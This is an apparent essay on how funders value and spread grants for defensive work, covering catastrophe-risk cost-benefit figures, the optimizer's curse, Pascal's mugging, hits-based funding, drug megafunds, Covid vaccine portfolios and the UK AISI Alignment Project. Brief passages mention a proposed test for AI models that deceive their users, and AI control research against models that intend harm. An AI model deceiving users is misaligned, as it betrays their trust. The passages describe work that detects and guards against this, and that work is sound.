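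Shulman and Thornley take their baseline risk mainly from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next century, Ord estimates a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a 17 percent chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people, or about 1.85 percent per decade. Since 5 billion is at least five ninths of the world's population, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a disaster over the next ten years.

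Shulman and Thornley then put together a set of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. The set would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it would cut the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the government's lowest value of $7 million per life, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years. The benefits exceed the costs even though Shulman and Thornley ignore deaths in other countries. With the government's main value of a life, a discount rate of 3 percent and their own best guess of a 0.5-point cut, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

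The assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points is the weak step. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many possible worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. But this only restates the claim, so anyone who doubts that the measures would work will doubt the thought experiment too.

Break-even analysis gives a better idea of how much the projects need to reduce risk. With their most cautious values, the whole set pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The requirement varies a lot between projects. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which breaks even if it removes about 1/700 of the AI risk they assume. The wastewater monitoring system would cost about $122 billion over the decade and would have to remove about 6 percent of the risk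 from engineered pandemics to break even. A set of projects can break even overall when some of them don't, so each needs its own calculation.

The pandemic measures have the firmest support because Shulman and Thornley can justify them without estimates of unprecedented disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century, which is a risk of about 1 percent a year. Cutting that risk to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. The loss and the original risk are based on past pandemics, but the size of the cut is a guess.

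Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a programme the best use of the money, especially for a philanthropist who cares about people everywhere. If the measures cut the risk by 0.1 points, they would save about 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. In 2011 Mueller and Stewart cited an expert group's estimate that spending $2 billion on childhood vaccination and nutrition could save 1.5 million lives, at about $1,300 each. Shulman and Thornley's own estimate of a 0.5-point cut lowers the cost of the safety measures to $16,000 a life, still 12 times as much as the health programmes. Cheap health programmes are limited in number, and a funder who values future generations will give extra weight to preventing extinction. But a funder who doesn't would need good evidence that a particular project removes far more risk per dollar than the full set of measures.

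## Judging a single project

A ceiling on spending for one danger doesn't settle whether a particular team should get a grant. The ceiling assumes that the protection works and that people use it. A grant buys only a chance of that. The research may fail, or it may succeed and sit unused, or another funder may have been about to pay for it anyway. A funder can add these possibilities to the calculation behind the ceiling:

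value of the grant = baseline risk × loss × share of the risk removed × chance the work succeeds × chance people adopt it × chance nobody else would have done it − expected harm from the work

Suppose a team asks for $2 million to build a tool that finds a common flaw in the software running power grids. The funder thinks there is a 5 percent chance that attackers will use such flaws in the next ten years to cause a blackout costing $100 billion.

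| Step | Funder's estimate | Value so far |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the work | 5 percent of $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Share of the risk removed if the tool works and utilities use it | 2 percent | $100 million |
| Chance that the tool works | 10 percent | $10 million |
| Chance that utilities adopt it, if it works | 50 percent | $5 million |
| Chance that nobody else would have built it | 60 percent | $3 million |

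The grant is worth $3 million, which is $1 million more than it costs, but the funder could easily be wrong about the estimates behind that value. If the chances of success and adoption are really half as high, at 5 percent and 25 percent, the grant is worth only $750,000. Halving just one of them gives $1.5 million, which is still less than the cost. The tool could also help attackers find the flaw. If there is a 1 percent chance that it raises the risk by as much as the funder hoped to lower it, the expected harm is 1 percent of $100 million, or $1 million, which cancels the original surplus.

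The last input in the table is often easier to estimate in years. Coefficient Giving assumes most of the benefits it pays for would have come eventually, so its staff estimate how much sooner a grant brings them (Hickman 2025, *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*). They use five years by default, fewer in busy fields and more in neglected ones. In the grid example, if the risk is the same in each of the ten years, having the tool six years sooner is worth as much as a 60 percent chance that nobody else would ever have built it.

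How much sooner a grant brings a result can matter more than the chance of success. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) describes a $320,000 grant for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap and widely used drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff gave the drug a 40 percent chance of passing its remaining trials and assumed the grant would bring it into use one year sooner. More than a year later, they thought the chance was closer to 30 percent but the speed-up was closer to three years. Together, these changes multiply the estimated value by 2.25. Staff also thought that widespread use might take ten years longer than they had assumed, by which time fewer people would have tuberculosis, but they still concluded that the grant looked better than before.

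Funders also have to decide which costs to count. For the tuberculosis grant, staff divided the benefit by $7 million, their rough figure for the whole programme, including later research and rollout. This gave a return of about 3,000 to one, where one is the benefit of an extra dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. If they had divided by the $320,000 grant alone, the return would have been about 67,500 to one. For the grid tool, funders likewise have to decide whether to count what utilities will pay to install it.

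Coefficient Giving's longest published example concerns a handheld device that detects lead in paint. Staff gave the project a 50 percent chance of turning the device into an accepted testing method. They assumed that countries with 20 percent of the developing world's lead exposure would then adopt it, that paint causes 5 percent of that exposure, and that testing would remove about a third of the exposure from paint in those countries. After adjusting for how much the grant would speed this up and for other people's share of the credit, they estimated a return of about 6,500 to one, against a required minimum of about 2,000. The return stayed above the minimum when they moved any one guess to the pessimistic end of its range. But their ranges allow adoption and the credit due to the development work to each be half the best guess. If both are that low, the return is about 1,600 to one,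 which is below the minimum.

Small errors in the same direction compound when many inputs are multiplied. If the funder of the grid tool is 20 percent too optimistic about each of the last four inputs, the estimate is more than double the true value, and the grant is worth less than $1.5 million.

Optimism of this kind is probably common. In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving writes that it suspects its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic". It adds that this, along with the real costs of failed bets, can be a practical reason to choose a safer grant over one whose expected value looks higher. Its checkable predictions have been fairly accurate. According to Hickman, an internal review of about 1,000 predictions found that events that staff had given a 40 percent chance happened about 35 percent of the time. But nobody can observe the share of a risk that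 a tool removed, so errors in estimating it could be much larger.

### Why the best-looking proposals disappoint

Even an unbiased funder will tend to overestimate the projects it picks. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Every estimate contains some error, and a project is more likely to rank first if the error is in its favour. Similarly, the builder who bids lowest for a contract has often underestimated the cost.

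Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest examples, in which all the projects are equally good and the errors in the estimates are random. If the errors have a standard deviation of $1 million, the estimate for the best-looking project is on average $850,000 too high when there are three projects and $1.54 million too high when there are ten. So a funder who reads more proposals should be more sceptical of the winner.

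Real differences between projects reduce the problem, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their numbers after a reader found an error in their simulation. When three projects have true values $1 million apart and the errors are the same size as before, the estimate for the winner is $540,000 too high, not the $220,000 in the original paper. The funder picks the best project 73 percent of the time.

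The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is truly best. The estimate for the truly best project is right on average, and that project is worth at least as much as the winner. So, on average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as the winner's true value.

The curse doesn't always lead to a bad choice. Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the mistake is in the estimate of the choice's value. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the top-ranked project is still the best one to pick. But a funder who overestimates a project's benefits may approve a grant that isn't worth its cost, as could happen with the grid tool.

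When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the ranking can be wrong too. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charity programmes, half of them well studied and half speculative. The two halves were equally effective on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. Picking the highest estimate meant picking a speculative programme 93 percent of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. A funder who ignored the speculative programmes and picked the well-studied one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives. This is a serious problem for AI safety, where a funder may have to compare a well-understood security fix with an untested research idea.

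Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of its class, by more when the estimate is less reliable:

corrected estimate = weight × estimate + (1 − weight) × class average

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of the errors ÷ spread of the true values)²)

Suppose grants for early-stage security tools are worth $1 million on average, and their true values have a spread (standard deviation) of $1 million. The errors in the funder's estimates for such tools have a spread of $2 million. The ratio of the error spread to the value spread is 2, its square is 4, and the weight is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. The corrected value of the grid tool is 0.2 × $3 million plus 0.8 × $1 million, which is $1.4 million, so the funder should turn it down. If the funder had tested a prototype and cut the spread of the errors to $500,000, the weight would be 0.8 and the corrected value $2.6 million, which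 would justify the grant.

In titotal's simulation this correction removed the overestimate completely, and choosing by the corrected ranking saved more lives than always choosing a well-studied programme. But titotal knew both spreads exactly, while a real funder never sees the true values and has to guess the spreads, which can introduce new errors. The formula also assumes that true values follow a bell curve. If a few projects are worth a hundred times the rest, as funders who look for rare big successes believe, the formula will mark those projects down too much. If every proposal in a round uses the same baseline risk for an AI catastrophe, an error in that number raises or lowers all the estimates together. Because the error doesn't favour any one proposal, the usual correction is too strong for the ranking, but the whole round may still be worth much less than the funder thinks.

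The charity evaluator GiveWell prefers to correct the inputs to a cost-effectiveness estimate. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* argues that people can apply common sense more easily to one input, such as the effect of deworming on adult income, than to the final figure. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal objects that GiveWell still treats each programme separately and does not adjust for the fact that it chooses among them.

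For defensive work, correcting the inputs is probably the better place to start. A funder can find out how often similar research has worked and how often utilities have adopted free security tools, then move an applicant's figures towards those rates. In Hickman's example from medicine, staff start from a 50 percent chance that a drug in a first-phase trial advances to the second phase, then adjust for the particular drug. No such records exist for the share of an AI risk that research removes, but the funder can at least spend more time checking any proposal that looks many times better than others of its kind.

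### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The grid grant has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of preventing the blackout, the product of all the percentages in the table. Multiplying that chance by the $100 billion loss gives an expected benefit of about $3 million. By the same reasoning, a one in a trillion chance would justify the grant if the loss were large enough. Philosophers disagree about whether funders should accept this.

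Expected value reasoning implies that funders should back a project with a tiny chance of success if the benefit would be large enough. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, compares saving one life for certain with paying for speculative research that has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence, and expected value theory favours the research. "Fanaticism" is the usual name for the view that a large enough benefit, however unlikely, is better than any certain one.

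A summary of Wilkinson's paper sets out the main argument for preferring a tiny chance of saving a vast number of lives to saving one life for certain. A 99.9999 percent chance of saving many lives seems better than a certainty of saving one. Reducing the chance by another one part in a million, while greatly increasing the number of lives, seems to make the gamble better again. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say either that the last gamble needn't be better than the certainty even if every step is an improvement, or that at some step no number of lives makes up for a tiny reduction in the chance of saving them.

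The objection is that anyone who reasons like this is easy to exploit. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses at first, noting that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

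Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* removes the magic from the story. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a plague, and that only a brewery with a sideline in vaccines can stop it. The stranger says the brewery will lose its electricity unless someone buys another pint. The descendant thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that all of this is true. If ten quadrillion people could live in the future, buying the pint saves ten lives on average. Even if humanity is 99 percent likely to die out later anyway, it still saves a tenth of a life, so he buys it. This version is closer to what funders face, because a real applicant can tell a story about preventing extinction without mentioning magic.

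Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, concludes that people should reject fanaticism and choose the certain benefit over the speculative research. Defenders of fanaticism warn that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. Barrett accepts this about first reactions, but thinks opposition to fanaticism grows as people reflect. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position in which reason permits a range of attitudes to long shots and rules out only the most complete versions of fanaticism and its opposite. Tarsney also argues that in practice most reasonable views will often agree with expected value, even when the probabilities look small, because people are so uncertain about how good or bad the rest of the world is that a small certain benefit barely changes the odds of the world turning out well. However, nobody has to wear protective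 equipment to work every day in case they are carrying a new disease that could end humanity.

Most defensive grants aren't muggings. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that societies routinely insure and take precautions against one-in-a-million risks, and the grid grant's chance of success is about 30 times higher than that. For funders, the most important difference is where the probability comes from. Safety engineers can get a one-in-a-million figure from accident records, while the mugger's victim made his up on the spot. The optimizer's curse applies fully to invented numbers like his. Almost worthless evidence should get almost no weight, so the corrected estimate is close to the average for strangers who promise miracles. This gives a funder a good reason to refuse, though it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because a fanatic can reply that even a tiny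 remaining chance is enough if the promised benefit is large enough.

Weak evidence should lower the estimate, but uncertainty about the loss can raise it. Suppose the funder's middle guess for the blackout is $100 billion, but the true figure is equally likely to be $10 billion or $1 trillion. The average of those two is $505 billion, so the grant's expected value rises fivefold because the funder became less sure. Tarsney makes the same point about estimates of how many people will live in the future. The arithmetic is correct, but applicants can benefit from describing a wider range of disasters. A funder can guard against this by also calculating the value with the middle guess, and with only the people alive today. If the grant is worth funding only in the most extreme case, the funder knows it's relying on the disputed kind of reasoning.

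Funders use a few rules to keep such claims in check. One is to require a minimum return well above break-even. GiveWell (2026) may, for example, support only programmes that it thinks do at least ten times as much good per dollar as giving cash to very poor people. Coefficient Giving's minimum in global health and wellbeing is the 2,000-to-one return that the lead project had to beat. A high minimum allows for over-optimistic estimates, since a grant that turns out half as good as expected is still useful. It can also rule out a lot of defensive work. The grid tool returns $1.50 per dollar, so if the losses fell on people earning about $50,000 a year, it would miss Coefficient Giving's minimum by a factor of more than a thousand. A government responsible for those people could still reasonably pay for it.

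Requiring a minimum return doesn't protect a funder from Pascal's mugging, because a large enough imagined loss will clear any bar. Coefficient Giving's other rules help more. The foundation doesn't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like. Staff consider the best and worst plausible outcomes, and want the worst to be acceptable. They also write down the odds of success before making a grant and later compare them with what happened. These forecasts are useful because a sound project usually leads to something a funder can check within a few years, which a mugger's story about the end of the world does not.

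### What to ask an applicant

Many funders start from a list of questions by George Heilmeier, who directed the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s. According to DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*, applicants should explain, without jargon, what they are trying to do, how people do it now, what is new in their approach, who would care if it worked, what the risks are, how much money and time it will take, and what the "mid-term and final exams" will be. ARPA-H (2024), the American health research agency modelled on DARPA, adds two questions, one about cost, accessibility and user experience, and one about how people might misperceive or misuse the programme.

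These are good questions, but defensive work needs some more specific ones, because applicants tend to describe the danger at length and say little about how their project would reduce it. The funder should ask for every step between the work and a smaller risk. Suppose a team wants to build a test for whether an AI model is deceiving its users. For the test to make anyone safer, it has to detect deception in models the team didn't train it on, a company has to run it before releasing a model, and the company has to delay or change the release if the model fails. Applicants often leave out that last step, though it may be the least likely, since a delay costs the company money.

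The funder should next ask who must adopt the work. The applicant should name the specific team that would use the test, not just "AI companies", and say how much time and computing power it would take and what the team uses now. The funder should then speak to that team directly, because applicants have a reason to overstate demand. If nobody has agreed to use the test, part of the grant may be better spent on adoption. The lead-paint project, for example, included work with a national government and training for its staff, as well as laboratory tests of the device.

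The funder should also ask what would show that the project had failed, and by when. The lead-paint team planned to measure 200 to 300 painted samples with both the handheld device and laboratory equipment, so a disagreement between the two would have shown that the method didn't work. The team building the deception test could agree in advance that the test fails if it misses more than a fifth of the deceptive models prepared by an outside group, or if it flags too many honest ones. An applicant who can't describe any result that would count as failure probably doesn't have a clear idea of success either.

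Two shorter questions cover the rest of the calculation. Asking "What will you do if we say no?" helps estimate the counterfactual, since a team that would go ahead with another funder's money needs the grant less. Asking "Who could use this to cause harm?" helps estimate the last term in the formula.

Applicants' first answers are often poor, but a funder doesn't have to reject them for that. For its Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute first asked for a short expression of interest, then invited shortlisted applicants to submit a full proposal and gave each of them a research sponsor to help improve it. This is a sensible way to find missing steps before spending any money. Help with writing can make a proposal look better without improving the project, so the people who help an applicant shouldn't also score the proposal.

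## Spreading money across projects that mostly fail

A funder that judges grants one at a time will find it hard to back long shots, because each will probably fail. The tool for finding flaws in power-grid software, for example, had a 10 percent chance of working. A funder with money for twenty such tools can expect about two to work, and if a success is valuable enough, two can justify the cost of all twenty. Funders call this approach hits-based funding, after the rare successes, or hits, that should outweigh the failures.

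### The case for hits-based funding

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wrote that it was open to funding work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. It compared a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths with a $1 million grant that has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so the foundation would find them equally promising.

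The example doesn't favour risky grants, but the foundation had other reasons to expect that the best grants would often be risky. The Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops helped start the Green Revolution, which people often credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill when few others would. One such success could make up for many failures. Foundations also don't answer to voters or shareholders, so they can accept failure more often than governments and companies. And an idea with strong evidence and wide support probably has enough money already.

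Open Philanthropy therefore rejected several rules that other funders follow. It would not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. It also would not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, since its staff were often friends with the people whose ideas they valued most. It argued that a rule is unsuitable if it would have discouraged the biggest past successes. But such a rule may also stop many bad ideas, which the historical examples leave out. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this problem and replied that its examples came from a fairly small set of major philanthropists. It tried to replace the rejected rules with other checks, mainly staff who know a field deeply and a search for the best arguments against a grant.

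Coefficient Giving still defends hits-based funding, though it now expects many of its grants to do about as well as predicted, some to achieve nothing, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. It describes three hits. From 2017 it gave several large grants to David Baker's laboratory, whose AI tools for designing proteins helped Baker win a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It was the first major funder of the campaign to let American cities build more housing, which has since won large zoning reforms in California and New York. It also paid for campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

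The foundation also names some disappointments among the work it has funded. Gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through wild mosquitoes to fight malaria, have advanced scientifically but have not yet saved lives. After Covid-19 the foundation funded advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but the US government never authorised most of the proposed spending. Both efforts aim to prevent disease, while none of the three hits is mainly defensive work. Five examples prove little, but they are less encouraging for a funder of defensive work than the foundation's overall record. The foundation also doesn't count the failures behind each hit, so readers can't work out a success rate from its examples.

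### The arithmetic of independent projects

If twenty projects each have a 10 percent chance of success, and they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 12 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore 88 percent. The general formula is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance that each project works)^(number of projects)

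| Number of projects | 10 percent chance each | 5 percent chance each | 1 percent chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 | 88 percent | 64 percent | 18 percent |
| 50 | over 99 percent | 92 percent | 39 percent |
| 100 | over 99 percent | 99 percent | 63 percent |

Adding projects makes it less likely that the funder ends up with nothing, but it doesn't improve the average return on each dollar. The formula assumes that projects succeed or fail independently, but safety projects often share an assumption that could make them all fail if it is wrong.

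A funder who expects most projects to fail can reasonably dismiss one failure as expected, but twenty in a row can be evidence that it overestimated the projects' chances. Suppose the staff think each project has a 10 percent chance of success, but a critic thinks the true figure is 2 percent. Twenty failures in a row would happen 12 percent of the time if the staff are right and 67 percent of the time if the critic is. Someone who first found the two views equally plausible should now be about 85 percent sure that the critic is right.

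### How a few successes dominate the total

Open Philanthropy drew an analogy with venture capital, in which investors buy shares in many young companies and earn most of their money from a few. Supporters of hits-based funding often quote figures from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture capital funds. Among funds that returned more than five times their investors' money, about 20 percent of deals produced about 90 percent of the returns, and about 40 percent of deals lost money. These funds lost money on a larger share of their deals than funds that returned between two and five times. They did better because they had more big wins and those wins were larger, returning about 70 times the original investment, compared with about 20 times at average funds.

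The size of a hit matters as much as how often hits happen. If one grant in twenty is a hit and the rest achieve nothing, a funder gets back 3.5 times its money on average when a hit is worth 70 times its cost, but only breaks even when a hit is worth 20 times its cost. In either case, a funder that makes only twenty such grants has a 36 percent chance of getting no hit at all.

The Horsley Bridge figures are weaker evidence for taking risks than they look, because the funds are grouped by their returns. A fund that happened to own part of one enormous success lands in the top group whatever its strategy was. The figures show that the best funds had many failures, but having more failures wouldn't by itself improve a fund's returns.

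Philanthropy may also have smaller hits than venture capital. In 2018 the research group Rethink Priorities compared the cost-effectiveness of developing seven vaccines and giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Four vaccines looked considerably worse than the nets, and the worst, an Ebola vaccine, was about 40 times worse. The best were about twice as good as the nets if 60 percent of people received the vaccine, and up to 30 times as good if it eradicated the disease, as with smallpox. A funder that had backed all seven might have done no better than one that bought nets, depending mostly on how much of the credit for ending smallpox goes to the research. Hits-based funding therefore makes most sense where there is no proven alternative like the nets, which is the case for much of AI safety.

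### The drug megafund

Drug companies face the same odds with private money. A drug that has not yet entered human trials has roughly a 10 to 15 percent chance of reaching the market, so a bank that lent to develop one such drug would probably lose the money. The financial economist Andrew Lo and his colleagues Fernandez and Stein proposed a "megafund" that would buy many drug projects and borrow against them together.

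Suppose a fund buys 100 projects for $10 million each, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming a drug worth $200 million. On average ten succeed, so the fund turns $1 billion into $2 billion. The chance of at least four successes, worth $800 million, is over 99 percent, so the fund can promise to repay lenders up to $800 million with very little risk of default. Pension funds and other cautious lenders can then pay for a large share of the research, while shareholders carry most of the risk. In simulations by Fernandez, Stein and Lo, funds of $5 billion to $15 billion returned an average of 8.9 to 11.4 percent a year to shareholders and 5 to 8 percent to lenders.

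*The Health of Nations Fund* (Cho, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to drug projects from around the world. Lo, a co-author, co-founded a company that sells this kind of analysis. Their fund has $12.5 billion, 70 percent of it borrowed. It spreads $10.1 billion across eight areas of medicine and four stages of development, from laboratory work to final trials. The other $2.4 billion buys royalties on 12 approved drugs, which bring in steady income to pay the lenders while the riskier projects mature.

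In 50,000 simulated runs of 14.5 years each, the shareholders earned an average of 12.0 percent a year. The fund produced an average of 24.7 approved drugs, and its shareholders lost money in only 1.5 percent of the runs. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of whether a return justifies its risk, was 1.37. It is the average return minus the return on a safe investment, here 4 percent, divided by the standard deviation of the returns, here 5.9 percentage points.

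This ratio is not comparable with the ones that investors usually quote for stock market funds, which use the variation in returns from one year to the next. Cho and colleagues used the variation between whole runs, in which good and bad years partly cancel out, so their ratio looks better.

Much of the fund's profit comes from buying cheaply. Cho and colleagues assume that the fund pays prices set by investors who demand a high return for holding risky drug projects. Pooling removes much of the risk, and the fund keeps the high return. When they recalculated prices using the lower returns investors demanded in 2021, the shareholders' return fell to 8.6 percent and the Sharpe ratio to 0.52. Separately, lowering the chance of success at every stage by 10 percent cut the return to 10.3 percent and the ratio to 0.76. These returns don't account for management fees.

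A charity or government would probably want a fund with less debt. When the fund borrowed nothing, shareholders earned only 8.4 percent a year, but it produced 28.9 approved drugs on average because it never had to close early to repay lenders. The nearest real example, the Global Health Investment Fund, is much smaller than any of these designs. It launched in 2013 with $108 million, backs about a dozen companies, and uses partial protection against losses to attract private investors.

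A megafund repays its lenders by selling drugs. Most defensive work has nothing comparable to sell, and even a fund for vaccines can lose money. Pooling projects still helps a charity or government that expects no repayment, because a board that would panic at one failed grant may accept eighteen failures out of twenty if it approved all twenty together in advance.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, a US federal programme that began in May 2020 and cost about $18 billion, backed a portfolio of six Covid-19 vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies. The Dispatch's *The Latest in the Global Race for a COVID Vaccine* lists them as those of Moderna, Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and Sanofi. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues) reports that vaccine candidates normally have about a 7 percent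 chance of success and take ten years. At those odds, six independent candidates would have had a 35 percent chance of producing at least one vaccine. American regulators cleared four of the six.

Some economists had asked for a much larger portfolio. In a newspaper article, Michael Kremer, Susan Athey and others argued that a 90 percent chance of one successful vaccine would take 15 to 20 candidates, a figure that *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* also cites. Kremer and Athey were also among the 14 economists who built a detailed model for choosing the number. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, assumed that a candidate succeeds only if four things go right. A vaccine against the virus has to be possible at all, the candidate's general technology has to work, the specific version of that technology has to work, and the candidate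 itself has to pass its trials and reach large-scale production. Multiplying the four chances gives the overall chance, as in these examples based on their August 2020 assumptions:

| Candidate | Any vaccine possible | Technology works | Version works | Candidate works | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established technology, final trials | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29 percent |
| mRNA, final trials | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 22 percent |
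| mRNA, first trials | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 10 percent |
| DNA, not yet in trials | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 4 percent |

The shared steps make similar candidates more likely to fail together, which changes the best choice. If a government has already backed a candidate in final trials that uses an established technology, adding a second of exactly the same type brings its chance of at least one success to 43.2 percent. Adding an mRNA candidate in final trials instead brings it to 43.5 percent, although the mRNA candidate is less likely to succeed by itself. Because all candidates share the first step, a 10 percent chance that no vaccine can work limits the chance of success to 90 percent, however many candidates the government backs.

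Ahuja and colleagues then estimated what each country would gain from having vaccines three months sooner, and chose the set of candidates that gave the largest gain after costs. The best American portfolio had 27 candidates. It cost $170 per person, about $55 billion in total, and had expected benefits of $923 per person. Chile, which had less output to lose, did best with 12 candidates. The best American number rose to 30 when they assumed that similar vaccines were more likely to fail together, and fell to 12 when they assumed that factory capacity cost four times as much.

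With half the budget, the best American portfolio had 18 candidates and still delivered 84 percent of the full budget's benefit. Each extra candidate raises the chance of having any vaccine by less than the one before. Extra capacity also saves less and less time. Doubling it halves the time needed to vaccinate everyone, and doubling it again saves only a quarter of the original time. The second half of the budget was still worth spending, because it cost $85 per person and returned about $148 in benefits.

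The United States spent less than this on fewer candidates. In early 2021, Ahuja and colleagues estimated that the country's early investment was worth about $390 billion. They estimated that the portfolio they had recommended would have been worth $557 billion and would have finished vaccinating the country in March instead of July. These estimates assume that people take doses as fast as factories can make them. American demand fell well short of that pace later in 2021, so the gap was probably smaller.

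More vaccines succeeded than the model predicted. By January 2021 only one heavily funded candidate had clearly failed, an Australian vaccine that caused false positives on HIV tests. Ahuja and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic or the world may have been lucky, and that spreading the money had so far "not been critical". A government with only the Pfizer vaccine would still have had a vaccine, though far too few doses. But nobody knew in mid-2020 which candidate would work. D'Souza and colleagues estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States about $26 billion a day, so buying extra vaccines as insurance against failure was cheap by comparison.

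### An AI safety portfolio

The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a clear example of a portfolio in AI safety. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of the applications. The funding totals £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

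UK AISI sought variety mainly through what it asked for. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* invited work in eleven areas:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity
- economics and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards
- cognitive science
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model
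- benchmarks
- methods for adjusting models after their main training
- AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that intends it

UK AISI chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. It wrote the questions separately for each discipline, so that a cryptographer or an economist could see where to start, and welcomed people new to the subject.

The funded projects are different enough that a discovery that ruined one would probably not ruin the other two. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or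 forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to steer a model towards safe behaviour.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave the final assessment of shortlisted applicants to an independent panel, not to the research sponsors who had helped them. Each of the fund's backers could also score proposals by its own criteria, which may have helped unusual ideas that only one backer liked. OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, told Business Today that its money would pay for more of the vetted projects without influencing the selection. OpenAI also wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working on more capable systems.

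The selection rules fit hits-based funding less well. The criteria in UK AISI's guidance were whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. These criteria are sensible, but they apply to proposals one at a time, and none covers what a proposal would add to the rest of the portfolio. Requiring feasible plans with clear outputs may also favour projects that are more likely to succeed. The published timetable allowed only a week for the first review, which eliminated most applicants, and a quick review can easily miss a good but strange idea.

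Nobody knows how likely these projects are to produce something important. If there are about 60 independent projects and each has a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one success is 95 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one success is 45 percent.

### Choosing the number, size and mix

The best number of projects depends mainly on whether one success is enough. If twenty teams are each securing a different water utility, every success protects different people and the benefits add up. The funder should then back every project that is worth more than it costs, and the number of other projects makes little difference. If twenty teams are trying to solve the same problem, a second solution adds much less than the first. In the extreme case where only the first solution has any value, the next project is worth:

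chance that it works × chance that all the others fail × value of a solution

A funder should keep adding projects until the expected benefit of one more falls below its cost. The table shows the best number of projects if they are independent and equally promising.

| Chance that each project works | Solution worth 100 times the cost of a project | Solution worth 1,000 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
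| 50 percent | 6 projects | 9 projects |
| 10 percent | 22 projects | 44 projects |
| 5 percent | 32 projects | 77 projects |

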